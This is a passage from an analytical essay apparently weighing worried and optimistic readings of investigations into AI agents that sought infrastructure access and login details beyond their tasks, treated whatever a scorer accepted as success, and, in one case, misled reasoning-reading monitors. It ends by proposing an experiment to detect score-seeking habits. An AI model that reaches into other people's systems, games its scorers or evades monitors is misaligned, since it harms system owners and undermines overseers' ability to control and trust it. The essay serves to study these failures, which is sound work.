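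Anthropic could replay its incidents with edited evidence. The METR and Redwood investigators could not do this with the internal model behind about 95% of the agents, because OpenAI had shut it down. They had to infer motives from what the agents wrote, and the reason an agent wrote down may not be the one that produced its action.

### A worried reading and an optimistic one

On the worried reading, these incidents show the early stages of what writers on AI risk predicted. Researchers have long argued that almost any goal gives a capable system reasons to acquire resources and access, and 66 of the 100 agents showed an interest in infrastructure or login details that went beyond their immediate needs. On this reading, wanting to pass a test was enough to produce that interest, without anyone instilling a wish for power. If training leaves a model with a general drive to score well, every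 improvement in its search makes it better able to act on that drive, and an agent that saves notes can carry its plans from one run to the next.

The optimistic reading starts with how easily small changes in the text altered the models' behavior. An explicit prohibition stopped Opus 4.7, and permission to quit stopped the internal research model. A system with a firm goal of its own should be harder to divert, unless it is hiding that goal. Developers can also fix many of the conditions that led to the incidents, such as impossible tasks, no way to quit and faulty isolation. And if failures become less consistent as tasks get longer, a model would struggle to carry out a long plan against its developers' wishes.

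Some people also hoped that a search in readable text would be easier to supervise. *Implications of the inference scaling paradigm for AI safety*, an essay from early 2025, likened the trade-off between computation in training and in use to the one between outer and inner optimizers. Its author expected reinforcement learning to reward sound reasoning steps and not just results, and partly for that reason judged inference scaling mildly good for safety. The author later withdrew that argument and concluded that more reinforcement learning on chains of thought would be bad for safety. In Anthropic's tests, automated monitors that read a model's reasoning also missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the model's repeated statements that nothing was real led the monitors to the same conclusion.

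The optimists have the stronger argument about hidden long-term aims, since none of these investigations found evidence of them. Their argument is weaker if they infer that goals supplied by a prompt are safe. The agents in both companies' incidents began with ordinary assigned tasks, and pursuing those tasks was enough to lead them into other people's systems. A model could also be consistently dangerous without a detailed plan. For example, a habit of treating whatever the scorer accepts as success could reappear in every run, even if the model remembered none of the others.

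Researchers could test for such a habit more directly by giving one model many unrelated tasks, with no shared notes and no other agents to imitate. Each task would include an option that would satisfy a scorer but defeat the user's purpose. In half of the runs, the prompt would state credibly that nobody would score the result. If the model took the option only when it expected a score, that would suggest it was choosing it to get the score. If it took the option equally often in both halves, it would more likely be repeating a habit it had learned from being scored.
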